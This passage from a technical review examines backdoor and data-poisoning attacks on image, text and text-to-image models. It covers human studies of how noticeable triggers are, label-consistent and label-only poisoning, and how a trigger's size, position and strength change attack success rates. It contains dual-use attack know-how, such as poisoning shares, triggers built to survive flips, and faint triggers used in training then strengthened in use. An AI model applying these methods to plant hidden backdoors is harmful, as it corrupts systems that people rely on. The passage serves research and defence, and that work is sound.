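A trigger can therefore be fully visible without looking suspicious. Participants were not asked which breed they saw, but a harness normally leaves enough of the dog visible to identify the breed.

Wang and colleagues also tested five less visible triggers. The WaNet warp had a fooling rate of 35.4%, and a method that hides a pattern specific to each image had a rate of 34.3%. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, had a rate of only 21.4%, although it scored very well on PSNR when Tajalli and colleagues measured it, using different pictures and possibly different settings. The blended picture and the stripes had fooling rates below 2%.

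These figures are not fully comparable with the 51.3% for the harness. In the harness test, the clean pictures also contained the trigger object, so people could only look for signs of editing. In the other tests, the clean pictures lacked the trigger, so any trace of it showed that a picture had been altered. This made the edited pictures harder to identify in the harness test. The difference is reasonable, because real dogs do wear harnesses but ordinary photographs do not contain hidden patterns.

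The approach also needs an object that suits every picture. Wang and colleagues tried a collection that mixed animals with vehicles and found that a red flower looked unrealistic in some of the vehicle pictures, while a collar had no sensible place on a vehicle. They suggest leaving out classes that don't suit the object. This makes the trigger more natural, but the attacker can no longer use it on every kind of input.

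### How strong noise must be before people notice it

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a much larger survey on evasion attacks. They recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific and showed each of them 50 pictures, one at a time. The pictures were 10 photographs of birds, each in a clean version and with adversarial noise at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw one example of the strongest noise and one of the weakest, each alongside a clean picture. They then said whether each of the 50 pictures had been perturbed.

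| Perturbation budget | How often people detected the noise |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost never |
| 2/255 | Seldom reliably |
| 4/255 | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | More than 80% of the time |

Four-fifths of the pictures contained noise, so a participant who called every picture perturbed would have scored 80% overall and 100% at every noise budget. The results at 8/255 therefore mean little unless people usually called the clean pictures unperturbed. They probably did, because they called nearly all the pictures at 1/255 unperturbed, and those differ very little from clean ones.

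The survey supports Liu and colleagues' earlier conclusion that noise of 8/255 is generally noticeable. Redgrave and Czajka infer that attacks at this strength may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. That follows if the attacker needs to hide the change, but not if people only have to classify the bird correctly. Redgrave and Czajka also had some stake in the result, since their proposed training method improves robustness most at low perturbation budgets.

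### Triggers in text

Since readers can see every added word, a text trigger has to sound natural. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with 34 students, 18 of them in computer science. For each trigger, a student saw five texts, one containing it, and chose the text that seemed least natural. Random guessing would pick the triggered text 20% of the time.

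Two of the triggers were topics. One backdoor responded to any question about Joe Biden, and the other, in a medical model, responded to questions involving a basketball player. Students identified these texts less than 20% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a question about a basketball injury is an ordinary one to ask a medical model.

The other two triggers were fixed sentences. The first was a demand in capital letters to see all the private details, placed at the end of an unrelated passage. Students found it 97.1% of the time (33 of 34 cases). When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a sentence directing the reader to an official website, detection fell to 44.1%. That is still more than twice the chance rate, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck.

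The second sentence was a stiff introduction to a chatbot's answer. After Chen and colleagues made it more casual, students found it in 8 of 34 cases (23.5%). This is close to chance, but with so few answers the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 40%, so the true detection rate could be twice the guessing rate. The interval is just as wide for the topic triggers, so their low scores do not show that people find them less often than they would by guessing.

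### From the test to a real inspection

Most of these participants knew that they were looking for an attack, and many had learned what to look for. Nguyen and Tran, Wang and colleagues, and Xiang and colleagues also mention no time limit. A driver passing a road sign has no warning and little time, so would probably notice less. Unsuspecting viewers are therefore likely to miss the triggers that these participants missed, and may also overlook ones that they often found, such as the warp.

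Other features of the tests could favour the attacker. In most of them, the people who designed the attack also chose the pictures, the strength of the trigger and the settings for rival attacks. The groups of participants were small, and the text study used only students, who may not inspect data as a professional would.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested human inspection as a defence. Zeng and Pan had also worked on Narcissus, a label-consistent attack. The researchers hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each of 16 attacks. Each person inspected 1,000 small photographs, 10% of which the attack had poisoned, and marked any they thought were not clean or did not match their labels.

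When an attack had changed both the picture and its label, inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned samples on average, similar to the 8.3% they missed when it had changed only the label. Inspectors therefore seem to have spotted most of these samples by their wrong labels, whatever the trigger looked like, as Guo and colleagues expected. The attack in the harness test gives its poisoned pictures the target label, but participants saw no labels, so the test did not cover this risk of detection.

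When the attack had altered only the picture, inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned samples. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of clean pictures across the study. At those rates, an inspector given 100 poisoned pictures and 900 clean ones would find about 14 of the poisoned pictures and flag about 82 of the clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned, little better than the 10% expected from picking at random. Zeng and colleagues used only 32×32 photographs, and people might notice more alterations in larger ones.

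Real collections can contain a far smaller share of poisoned samples than any of these tests. A small trial in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), which presents an attack on text classifiers, comes closer. Six doctoral students in machine learning, who had read the paper carefully, looked for one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones. They had unlimited time but did not see the labels or know how many sentences, if any, were poisoned. Two of them found the poisoned sentence. The researchers draw no conclusion, because the trial was small and even 1% is an unrealistically high share of poison. The result is also hard to interpret without the number of clean sentences the students flagged. Two successes would be very unlikely by luck if each student had flagged one sentence, but not if each had flagged ten.

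False alarms matter more as poisoned samples become rarer. Zeng and colleagues cite a label-consistent attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the training data, or 50 pictures out of 100,000. If an inspector recognised those pictures as well as Nguyen and Tran's participants recognised the warp, the inspector would find about 31 of the 50 but also flag about 17,400 clean pictures. Only about one in 570 flagged pictures would be poisoned.

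## Poisoning experiments in which every training label must look correct

In a standard backdoor attack, a trigger that preserves the class makes the poisoned sample easier to catch. Suppose an attacker pastes a small patch onto a photograph of a cat and gives it the target label "bird". Because the patch is human-invariant, people still see a cat and can tell that the label is wrong.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how much wrong labels help someone inspecting the data to find poisoned pictures. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Using a separate classifier trained on 1,024 clean pictures, they ranked the training set by the probability the classifier gave each picture's label, lowest first. The first 300 pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were clearly mislabelled. A random selection of 300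 would contain fewer than one poisoned picture on average.

Deleting those 20 would probably not stop the attack, because about 75 mislabelled pictures were enough when Turner and colleagues reproduced it. But anyone who finds 20 pictures with the same patch and a wrong label has good reason to check the rest.

### Why correct labels weaken the trigger

Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a label-consistent attack, in which a person would give every poisoned picture x_p its target label t, written h*(x_p) = t. To meet this condition, the attacker has to start from pictures of the target class.

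The obvious method is to paste the patch onto pictures of birds and keep the label "bird". Turner and colleagues tried this for each of the ten classes. Even when they poisoned 25% of a class, or 1,250 pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. With fewer than 300 poisoned pictures, the attack was ineffective.

Adding a patch to a few correctly labelled bird pictures fails because a model can learn to recognise a bird from the bird itself. The model doesn't need the patch to get any of the pictures right, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. A patched cat labelled "bird" has the opposite effect because only the patch predicts the label. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, also say that mislabelled attacks are strong because the samples are hard to learn from their content and the identical patch on all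 of them offers a shortcut.

In the three-number example used for Manoj and Blum's theorem, the correct weights (1, 0, 0) got every poisoned sample wrong, so the learner had to put weight on x₃, the trigger's coordinate. But if the attacker may add the trigger only to inputs that are already positive, these weights get every poisoned sample right. A learner that only minimises its errors can then ignore x₃, and the theorem no longer guarantees a backdoor.

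### Pictures that are hard for a model and easy for people

Turner and colleagues made the attack work again by altering the bird pictures before adding the patch, so that a model could not easily learn to recognize the birds from their own features. One method used an image generator to move each picture part of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, was an evasion attack that perturbed each picture to mislead a separate classifier they had already trained. The altered pictures are human-invariant adversarial inputs placed in the training data. People still see a bird, but the features that the model detects match other classes, so it has to use the patch to predict "bird".

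To check this explanation, Turner and colleagues tracked the model's loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the label, on 300 poisoned pictures of automobiles. With the patch, the loss was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. Without it, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout training, so the model had not learned to recognise these automobiles by their appearance. When they poisoned every picture in a class, the model relied so heavily on the patch that it misclassified all clean test pictures of that class.

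Making the pictures harder to learn does not always strengthen the attack. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned pictures, a little noise strengthened the attack but a lot weakened it. Heavy noise removes the picture's features, so the model learns to rely on the patch only when other features are missing. When the attack is used, the patch has to override the features of a clear picture of a cat. An adversarially perturbed picture of a bird contains features of other classes, so the model must learn to ignore them when the patch is present. Turner and colleagues think the generator worked less well for the same reason, since its pictures were blurry and lacked strong features of any class.

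Larger perturbations made the attack more successful but the labels less plausible, so Turner and colleagues capped the L2 distance at 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 1.2 on the 0–1 scale. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each value by about 5/255. Within this cap, 75 poisoned pictures, 1.5% of the class, gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes, and accuracy on clean pictures did not noticeably change. These figures are for a fully visible patch in one corner and training without random flips and crops. The attack was weaker when the separate classifier had a different design from the victim's model and was trained on a different set of pictures, but it still worked far better than pasting the patch onto unaltered birds.

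The researchers report that every poisoned picture they inspected was consistent with its label, but they did not have other people classify the pictures. They knew the correct labels, and it is easier to accept "bird" as the label for a distorted picture than to come up with it unprompted. An earlier version of the work, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, requires only that the label be plausible, and notes that standard datasets already contain many poor pictures.

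Other experiments give some indirect evidence that the poisoned pictures still look correctly labelled. Sharif and colleagues found that people classified ordinary adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures almost as well as clean ones at an L2 distance of 6, about five times the cap. But Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations with robust models, and Gaziv and colleagues later found that such perturbations are far more likely than ordinary ones to change what people see. Having people label the poisoned pictures would settle the question.

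An automated filter like the one that exposed the mislabelled samples may also flag the label-consistent ones, because the altered birds are designed to be difficult for classifiers. Turner and colleagues accept this in the earlier version. Label consistency protects the attacker at the next step, when a person opens the flagged picture and finds a bird labelled "bird".

### What the condition costs

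Later researchers have tried to make label-consistent attacks work with fewer samples. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to generate the trigger while repeatedly testing it on a stand-in for the victim's model. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one fixed, faint pattern of a kind that hardly ever appears in natural photographs. Both change the trigger but not the birds. If the trigger is easy enough to learn, a model may learn it even though the birds are recognisable without it.

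The two papers also compared older attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures are attack success rates, and all the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. The first two columns of figures come from Huynh and colleagues, and the last comes from Yang and colleagues.

| Attack | 2,500 poisoned pictures | 25 poisoned pictures | 20 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 5.5% | 0.8% | Not tested |
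| Turner and colleagues | 65.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Faint stripes | 69.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Narcissus | 89.1% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Checkerboard | Not tested | Not tested | 95.7% |

The plain patch barely works even when the attacker has poisoned half of the target class, as in the first column. An attack that succeeds 60% or 70% of the time at that level is inefficient compared with a mislabelled attack, which needs only about 75 pictures. With 20 to 25 pictures, most of the older attacks do nothing.

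Checkerboard seems to remove the disadvantage on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues even report 74.4% success with a single poisoned picture. But the last two columns also show how much these comparisons depend on the experimenter's settings. COMBAT's success rate falls from 72.3% to 6.1% and Narcissus's from 47.9% to 0.5%, although the number of poisoned pictures hardly changes. This is probably partly because Huynh and colleagues allowed both attacks a perturbation budget of 16/255 in the 25-picture test, while Yang and colleagues limited them to 10/255. In each paper's comparison, the attack it introduces has the highest success rate.

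The result also varies with the victim's model. With the same 20 pictures, Checkerboard succeeded 98.8% of the time on one convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, but only 35.8% of the time on a small vision transformer. With 100 pictures, its success rate on the transformer rose to 53.6%.

Yang and colleagues needed many more samples for ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. With a budget of 16/255, they reached a rate of 83.8% by poisoning 520 pictures and 59.2% by poisoning 460. The 520 pictures are only 0.4% of the training set, but they must all come from the target class, where they make up 40% of about 1,300 pictures. Somebody who checked 100 random pictures from that class would see about 40 poisoned ones, compared with probably none or one in 100 from the whole set. An attacker who may use wrong labels can draw on every class.

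The faint pattern should not change the class of a photograph, but it may still be visible. Both of Yang and colleagues' perturbation budgets are above 8/255, the level at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed noise.

Requiring correct-looking labels also makes it harder for defenders to produce working attacks to test against. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two established label-consistent attacks had success rates of only 48.2% and 1.8% with 10% of the target class poisoned. Its main tests therefore poison 50% of the class. A defence that succeeds in those tests has been tried against much more poison than an attacker hoping to escape notice would use.

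As of November 2026, *HalluProbe* (2026), a defence for models that answer questions about images, still describes label-consistent backdoors as stealthier but generally weaker than mislabelled ones. Checkerboard is one exception. Another comes from Dao and colleagues, who use physical objects as triggers and report that correctly labelled samples work better than mislabelled ones in some difficult settings.

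### When the trigger works without the backdoor

A strong trigger can also mislead an unpoisoned model. Huynh and colleagues found that their trigger generator tended to drift towards ordinary evasion attacks. In one version, the trigger produced the target label for 94.7% of test pictures on a poisoned model and 91.3% on an unpoisoned one, so the poisoned samples had contributed almost nothing.

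Huynh and colleagues fixed this by requiring that a clean classifier still label the triggered picture correctly. The trigger's success rate fell to 6.6% on the unpoisoned model and rose to 97.7% on the poisoned one. The clean classifier stands in for the true labeller. If a trigger made people see a cat as a bird, a good clean classifier would probably answer "bird" too, and the requirement would rule that trigger out. A correct answer from the classifier is weaker evidence that people would still label the picture correctly, because the classifier might keep its answer when people change theirs.

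The same control helps interpret any attack success rate. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 5.2% of pictures with the Checkerboard pattern, so nearly all of that attack's 95.7% success rate came from the poisoned samples.

### Sentences and captions

An attacker has fewer ways to change text while keeping its label correct. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of label-consistent attacks on text to the trigger, which must fit the original passage without distorting its meaning. For example, adding "I had hoped for more" to a glowing film review might make readers doubt the label "positive".

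Text-to-image models learn to draw pictures from written descriptions by training on captioned pictures, so the counterpart of a correct label is a caption that matches its picture. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, describes earlier attacks as mostly relying on mismatched pairs, which are often easy to detect. Its own attack adds nearly imperceptible noise to the picture and rewords the caption so that the two still match. People must still see the same content in the picture and find the same meaning in the caption.

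According to Papernotes, a website with machine-written summaries of research papers, people judged the attack successful 97.2% of the time on average across three target concepts. For the one concept with a direct comparison, its success rate was 99.4%, compared with 97.8% and 99.9% for two earlier attacks with mismatched captions. Matching captions therefore reduced the success rate little or not at all. However, the attacker supplied a large share of the data: 50 poisoned pairs and 300 supporting ones, alongside 3,300 clean pairs.

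Papernotes also describes a direct check of consistency. Three annotators looked through the 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and marked every poisoned pair as consistent. This is better evidence than the researchers' own inspection would be, but annotators who approved everything without looking would have given the same result. Including some deliberately mismatched pairs would have made the evidence stronger.

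The CVPR paper presents its attack as the first label-consistent one for text-to-image models. Whether it is the first depends on who judges consistency, because *Backdooring Bias (B2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) had already created poisoned pairs that pass automated filters for agreement between text and picture. With 400 poisoned pictures, its attack produced the chosen bias in the model's output about 93% of the time on average. Captions leave more room than class labels for this kind of attack. A caption seldom lists everything in a picture, so an attacker can manipulate an unmentioned detail, such as how a person looks, without contradicting the text.

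### Attacks that change only the labels

In a clean-image attack, the attacker instead changes some of the training labels and leaves every picture unaltered. An outside firm that annotates data but does not collect it could do this. Because the poisoned samples are mislabelled, these attacks are not label-consistent.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied one such attack, called FLIP. It chooses which labels to change so that training on them affects the model much as training on triggered pictures would, even though the trigger never appears in the training data. They changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%, and the resulting model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

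Clean-image backdoors lower accuracy on clean data, whereas label-consistent attacks usually leave it almost unchanged. Xu, Yang and colleagues explain this loss in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (AAAI 2026). If the relabelled pictures share a feature, a similar proportion of ordinary test pictures will have it too, and the model will misclassify them. The loss therefore grows with the proportion of labels the attacker changes.

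Xu and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by using a feature that already occurs in some pictures but has little to do with the class, such as a background colour. Averaged over six image collections, their attack succeeded 92.1% of the time with 0.5% of the data relabelled, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The earlier method they compare it with succeeded 50.9% of the time with 10% relabelled, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. They also found FLIP much weaker than Dey and Islam did, with an average accuracy loss of more than 8 points for a success rate above 50%. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Dey and Islam attacked one class at a time and prepared the attack with the same network design as the victim's, while Xu and colleagues tried to get triggered pictures of every class classified as one target class and included harder collections.

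In the attack by Xu and colleagues, a generator redraws the input with the chosen feature at inference time. They designed the generator to keep the feature separate from the class, but it learned this separation from labelled data, so only people's answers could confirm that a redrawn horse is still a horse.

In principle, someone who compares pictures with labels can catch a clean-image attack. At FLIP's rate of 3%, a random sample of 300 pictures would contain about nine wrong labels, but at 0.5% it would contain only one or two. The mislabeled pictures also have no patch in common, so an inspector could easily take the wrong labels for ordinary annotation mistakes.

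Dey and Islam tested whether software could find the changed labels. One check compared each picture's label with the labels of the 20 pictures most similar to it. Its score was how often it ranked a changed label as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. For an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 55% when it measured similarity using features from the poisoned model, which had already adapted to the wrong labels. It scored 97% using features from a network trained without any of the labels. Turner and colleagues' separate classifier had a similar advantage because it was trained only on clean pictures.

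A backdoor sometimes survived even when the detection score was high. Using a related check, Dey and Islam deleted about 6% of the training pictures and retrained the model. The attack that made the model classify trucks as deer then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 99.7%, but the attack that made it classify dogs as cats still succeeded 24.3% of the time, down from 94.7%. They had counted beforehand how many pictures in each class could take the false label and still match the labels of at least half of their nearest neighbours, and found 265 dogs but no trucks. At 32×32 pixels, a person might also accept some of those dogs as cats.

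## Experiments that vary a trigger's size, position and visibility

The attacks compared so far differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of the trigger, some experimenters keep the attack the same and change only the trigger's size, position or strength. Their results show how much success an attacker gives up to meet each of the three demands. These experimenters rarely had people classify the triggered pictures, so they usually argue for human-invariance from how much of the picture the trigger covers, and where.

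### Size

Human-invariance sets no fixed limit on a trigger's size, because a patch that leaves a large dog recognisable can completely hide a small one. The stricter conditions of indistinguishability and non-suspicion set no fixed limit either. Indistinguishability rules out a patch of any size if people can find it by comparing the patched picture with the original, and non-suspicion depends on the setting.

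Researchers often give a trigger's size in pixels, which is misleading when pictures differ in size. A 3×3 patch covers 0.9% of a 32×32 picture but 0.02% of a 224×224 one. Percentages can be unclear too. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, list one earlier trigger as 25% of the image, which means a quarter of the picture if the figure refers to area but a sixteenth if it refers to side length.

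Abad and colleagues trained more than 10,000 backdoored classifiers, using four standard networks and three image datasets. They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, as well as the share of data they poisoned. They mislabelled the poisoned samples. The patch's sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so it covered 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of the image's area.

These small differences in size had large effects. In one setting, with 1% of the training data poisoned, increasing the patch's side from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90% on one network and from about 10% to more than 80% on another. The researchers appear to count pictures that already belong to the target class, so with ten classes a 10% success rate means that the trigger has no effect. Size mattered more than the amount of poison, and with the largest patch, adding more poisoned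 samples made little difference.

Even that patch covers less than 1% of the picture, so people would normally still recognise the object. In these experiments, an attacker could reach a high success rate with a trigger much too small to stop people classifying the picture correctly.

A larger patch does not always help the attacker. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked a model that learns from captioned photographs collected from the web. They added a checkerboard patch to 75 of 3 million training pictures and gave them captions that matched the target label. They then measured how similar the model's internal representations of two triggered pictures were, compared with those of two clean ones, because counting errors would have required training many more models. They had found that pictures with similar representations tend to get the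 same label.

On 224×224 images, a 2×2 patch failed, but a 4×4 patch, which covers 0.03% of the image, worked. The effect increased with patch size up to 16×16, or 0.5% of the image. Larger patches did not work significantly better, and the effect may have declined at 32×32, or 2%.

Saha and colleagues, whose attack hides the trigger during training, found that success kept rising with size. They trained models to separate two classes and pasted the patch at random positions on pictures from one of them:

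| Side of the patch | Share of a 224×224 picture | Triggered pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 0.4% | 63.0% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| 60 pixels | 7.2% | 11.8% |

The researchers note that a bigger patch may cover the main object in some positions, which makes the attack easier. If people can't recognise the object either, the model's error is not evidence of a successful human-invariant attack. An unpoisoned model correctly classified 98.7% of the pictures with a 30-pixel patch, so that patch seldom hid the object. The researchers report no such check for the 60-pixel patch, and some of its extra success may come from covering the object.

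### Position

A human-invariant trigger must not cover or imitate the part of the picture that determines its class, such as the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. Requiring a trigger to be indistinguishable doesn't rule out any position outright, while a non-suspicious trigger has to go where people would expect to see something like it.

Abad and colleagues placed the patch in the middle of the image and in each of the four corners. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the two smaller patches worked less well in the middle than in the corners, while the position of the largest hardly mattered. For the digits, they attribute the poor results in the middle to the patch overlapping the number. A patch there could also change which digit people see. The researchers had enlarged the digits to 64×64 pixels, and at that size their largest patch is about 5 pixels wide, enough to fill a narrow gap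 or cut a thin stroke.

On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the result was the opposite. Patches in the middle worked, while patches in the corners mostly had success rates near zero, so no position was best for every collection. The researchers suggest that the middle worked better on TinyImageNet because its objects are not generally centred. An attacker on this collection would have a reason to place the patch in the middle, where it may well overlap the object, though a patch of this size would seldom hide the object.

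A trigger's colour also matters. A white patch in the corner of a handwritten digit image worked, but a black patch in the same corner had little success because the corner is usually black already. The black patch is indistinguishable only because it changes almost nothing in the image, which also leaves the model with nothing to learn.

An attacker may not be able to move the trigger whenever it covers something important in a picture. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained models on CIFAR-10 pictures with a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. A corner is a sensible choice because it seldom contains the object. Saha and colleagues put their 8×8 patch in a corner of CIFAR-10 pictures because a patch at a random position might have hidden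 the object completely.

A short calculation shows how the risk grows with size. Suppose that people need one small detail, well inside the picture, to identify the object. A patch s pixels wide, placed at random in a picture n pixels wide, covers that detail with probability

s² / (n − s + 1)².

This is 0.5%, 2.4% and 13% for the three patches in the table, and about 10% for an 8×8 patch on a 32×32 picture. If a picture loses its class whenever it loses the detail, these figures are estimates of Manoj and Blum's β, the share of inputs whose true label the trigger changes.

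An attacker who can poison more data has more freedom in where to place the patch. Carlini and Terzis compared patches fixed in the upper left corner of the poisoned pictures with patches in random positions. They expected the fixed patch to work better because it is easier to learn, and with 75 poisoned pictures it did. It made triggered pictures more alike by 2.5 on their scale, which is based on how much the similarity of clean pictures varies, while the randomly placed patch had almost no effect.

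Above about 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the data, the order reversed, and random placement gave a much stronger backdoor. This backdoor worked just as well when the patch appeared in random places at test time, so an attacker could choose a spot in each picture where the patch hides nothing important.

Ordinary training methods can also defeat a trigger with a fixed position. Many training programs randomly flip and crop images to give the model more variety. A flip moves a corner patch to the other side, and a crop of two pixels can remove most of a 3×3 patch. When Turner and colleagues added random flips and crops to training in their label-consistent attack, the patch in one corner became essentially ineffective.

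They solved this by putting a copy of the patch in each corner, mirrored so that the pattern looks the same after a flip. Without flips and crops, the single-patch and four-corner triggers worked about equally well. The four-corner trigger worked better with flips and crops than without them. The researchers suspect that flips and crops make the pictures harder to learn, which leads the model to rely more on the trigger. Four 3×3 patches cover 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but they are all in the corners, so they reduce human-invariance only slightly. They do make the trigger more conspicuous than a single patch of the same strength.

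The user of a finished model can flip pictures too. In tests by Li and colleagues, flipping each picture before classification cut the success rate of a plain patch from 100% to about 1%. Turner and colleagues' attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, probably because its four-corner pattern survives a flip. Shrinking each picture slightly and padding it back to its original size moved that trigger, and the attack's success rate fell below 5%. The attacker can respond by applying random changes of this kind to the poisoned pictures before training.

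### Strength

Human-invariance does not limit the strength of a trigger that stays clear of the object, so a corner patch can have full contrast. A strong enough pattern placed over the object will hide the object. Indistinguishability limits a trigger's strength wherever it is placed, and non-suspicion limits it where a strong pattern would look out of place.

Some definitions of a trigger limit how much it can change the input. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) define a trigger as a function π that moves an input x only a small distance, d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁, and makes the model assign π(x) the target label with probability at least 1 − ε₂. Mixing a second picture τ faintly into x fits this definition, because the triggered picture is (1 − α)x + ατ and no colour value changes by more than α. The researchers acknowledge that for a warp, it is not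 always clear which distance measure would make the change small.

The true label does not appear in this definition, so it is closer to indistinguishability than to human-invariance.

Turner and colleagues varied the trigger's strength. They added a fixed amount to an image's pixels where a black-and-white pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black, instead of replacing the pixels with the pattern. The amounts were 16, 32, 64 and 255 on the 0–255 scale, where 255 gives the original, fully visible patch. They poisoned pictures of dogs, which also carried the adversarial noise that makes them hard to learn.

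The fainter triggers did not work with 75 poisoned pictures, but all four strengths worked with 300. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of strength from 16 to 64, then stayed about the same up to 255. An attacker can therefore make up for a fainter trigger by poisoning more pictures, but this gives an inspector more chances to find one.

At a strength of 16, the trigger is no longer the largest change to the picture. Even when it appears in all four corners, it changes the picture by an L2 distance of at most about 166 on the 0–255 scale, while the adversarial noise may reach 300. Making the trigger even fainter would do little to hide the changes from someone who could compare the poisoned picture with the original.

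Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, measured how their attack's success depends on PSNR, the similarity score that rises as the average change to the pixels gets smaller. The attack gives each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet its own faint pattern, so the attacker can choose any class as the target label. A network generates all the patterns together and gives related patterns to similar classes, so the poisoned pictures of one class can strengthen the backdoors of others. For comparison, they also generated patterns without these links.

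The table shows the results with about eight mislabelled pictures per class, or 0.62% of the training set. (The paper's caption gives 0.062%, but that would be less than one picture per class, and elsewhere the paper reports the same 91.3% at 0.62%.) The second column shows how much each colour value would change at each PSNR limit if the change were spread evenly.

| PSNR limit | Equivalent even change | Success with linked patterns | Success without links |
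|---|---|---|---|
| 26 decibels | 13/255 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 decibels | 10/255 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 decibels | 8/255 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 decibels | 6/255 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 decibels | 5/255 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

Between 26 and 34 decibels, the linked patterns lost 11 percentage points, while the unlinked ones lost nearly all their effectiveness. How much a fainter trigger weakens the attack therefore depends heavily on how the attacker makes the trigger, and also on the data. On CIFAR-10, which has too few classes for the patterns to reinforce one another much, the linked attack reached only 72.0% with the same share of poisoned data.

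Lin and colleagues call their triggers imperceptible, based on similarity scores and enlarged pictures. Redgrave and Czajka's survey suggests otherwise, since people detected noise of 4/255 more than half the time and every row of the table is above that level. At the strong end, with a PSNR of 26 decibels, the new triggers also had worse SSIM and LPIPS scores than an older attack with a PSNR of only 19.3.

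The case for human-invariance is stronger. On pictures of this size, the limits correspond to L2 distances of about 8 to 19, and the researchers computed the patterns with an ordinary classifier. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from an ordinary classifier barely affected people's answers even at an L2 distance of 30. People would probably notice these triggers but still classify the pictures correctly.

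### Faint in training, plain in use

An attacker can use a different trigger strength at test time than in the poisoned training data. Turner and colleagues poisoned each class in turn with the four-corner trigger at a strength of 16, then tested each model with both that faint trigger and the fully visible one. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded almost every time.

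The three-number example from the proofs shows why this can work. The trigger there raised one input's score from −0.7 to 1.3 by adding 1 to x₃, which has a weight of 2. A weaker trigger that adds 0.2 leaves the score at −0.3, so the attack fails. A stronger one that adds 5 raises the score to 9.3, so the attack succeeds by a wider margin.

Neural networks behaved similarly in the experiments, although they are not linear. Li and colleagues trained with a grey patch of value 128 and varied its brightness at test time. The attack's success rate dropped sharply when they made the patch darker but did not change when they made it brighter. Abad, Franch and colleagues measured the average shift that a trigger causes in a backdoored network's internal representation, then added increasing amounts of that shift to the representations of 100 clean pictures. The probability of the target label rose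 from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 0.6 times the full shift and nearly 100% at the full shift, and it stayed there at 1.5 times the full shift.

The attack of Saha and colleagues is the extreme case, since the visible trigger patch never appears in the training data. Hiding the patch barely weakened the attack. With 100 poisoned pictures, models classified 43.7% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 42.4% when the poisoned pictures were mislabelled and visibly contained the patch. Halving the limit on pixel changes in the poisoned pictures, from 16 to 8 on the 0–255 scale, also had little effect, raising accuracy on triggered pictures only from 43.7% to 46.0%.

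These figures depend on a setting that favours the attacker, in which the victim retrained only the last layer of a network that the attacker also had. In a separate test, the researchers prepared the poison with an earlier layer. Models then classified 50.4% of triggered pictures correctly when the victim retrained the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers.

Whether an attacker can use a conspicuous trigger depends on who sees the input. If people check the training images but nobody watches the finished model sort uploaded photographs, the trigger has to be faint or absent in training, while in use it only has to leave the class people would assign unchanged. At a border gate with officers beside it, the input must also not look suspicious. If the attacker trains the model for a client who never sees the training data, the trigger can be conspicuous in training and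 faint in use, but the attacker then loses the advantage of strengthening it after training.

Strengthening a trigger is least likely to change how people classify an image when the trigger is small and away from the object. A corner patch at full contrast hides no more of a bird than a faint one does. A pattern over the whole image hides more as it gets stronger, and a second picture blended into the image eventually replaces it. An experimenter who strengthens a whole-image trigger at test time therefore needs to check again that people still classify the image correctly.

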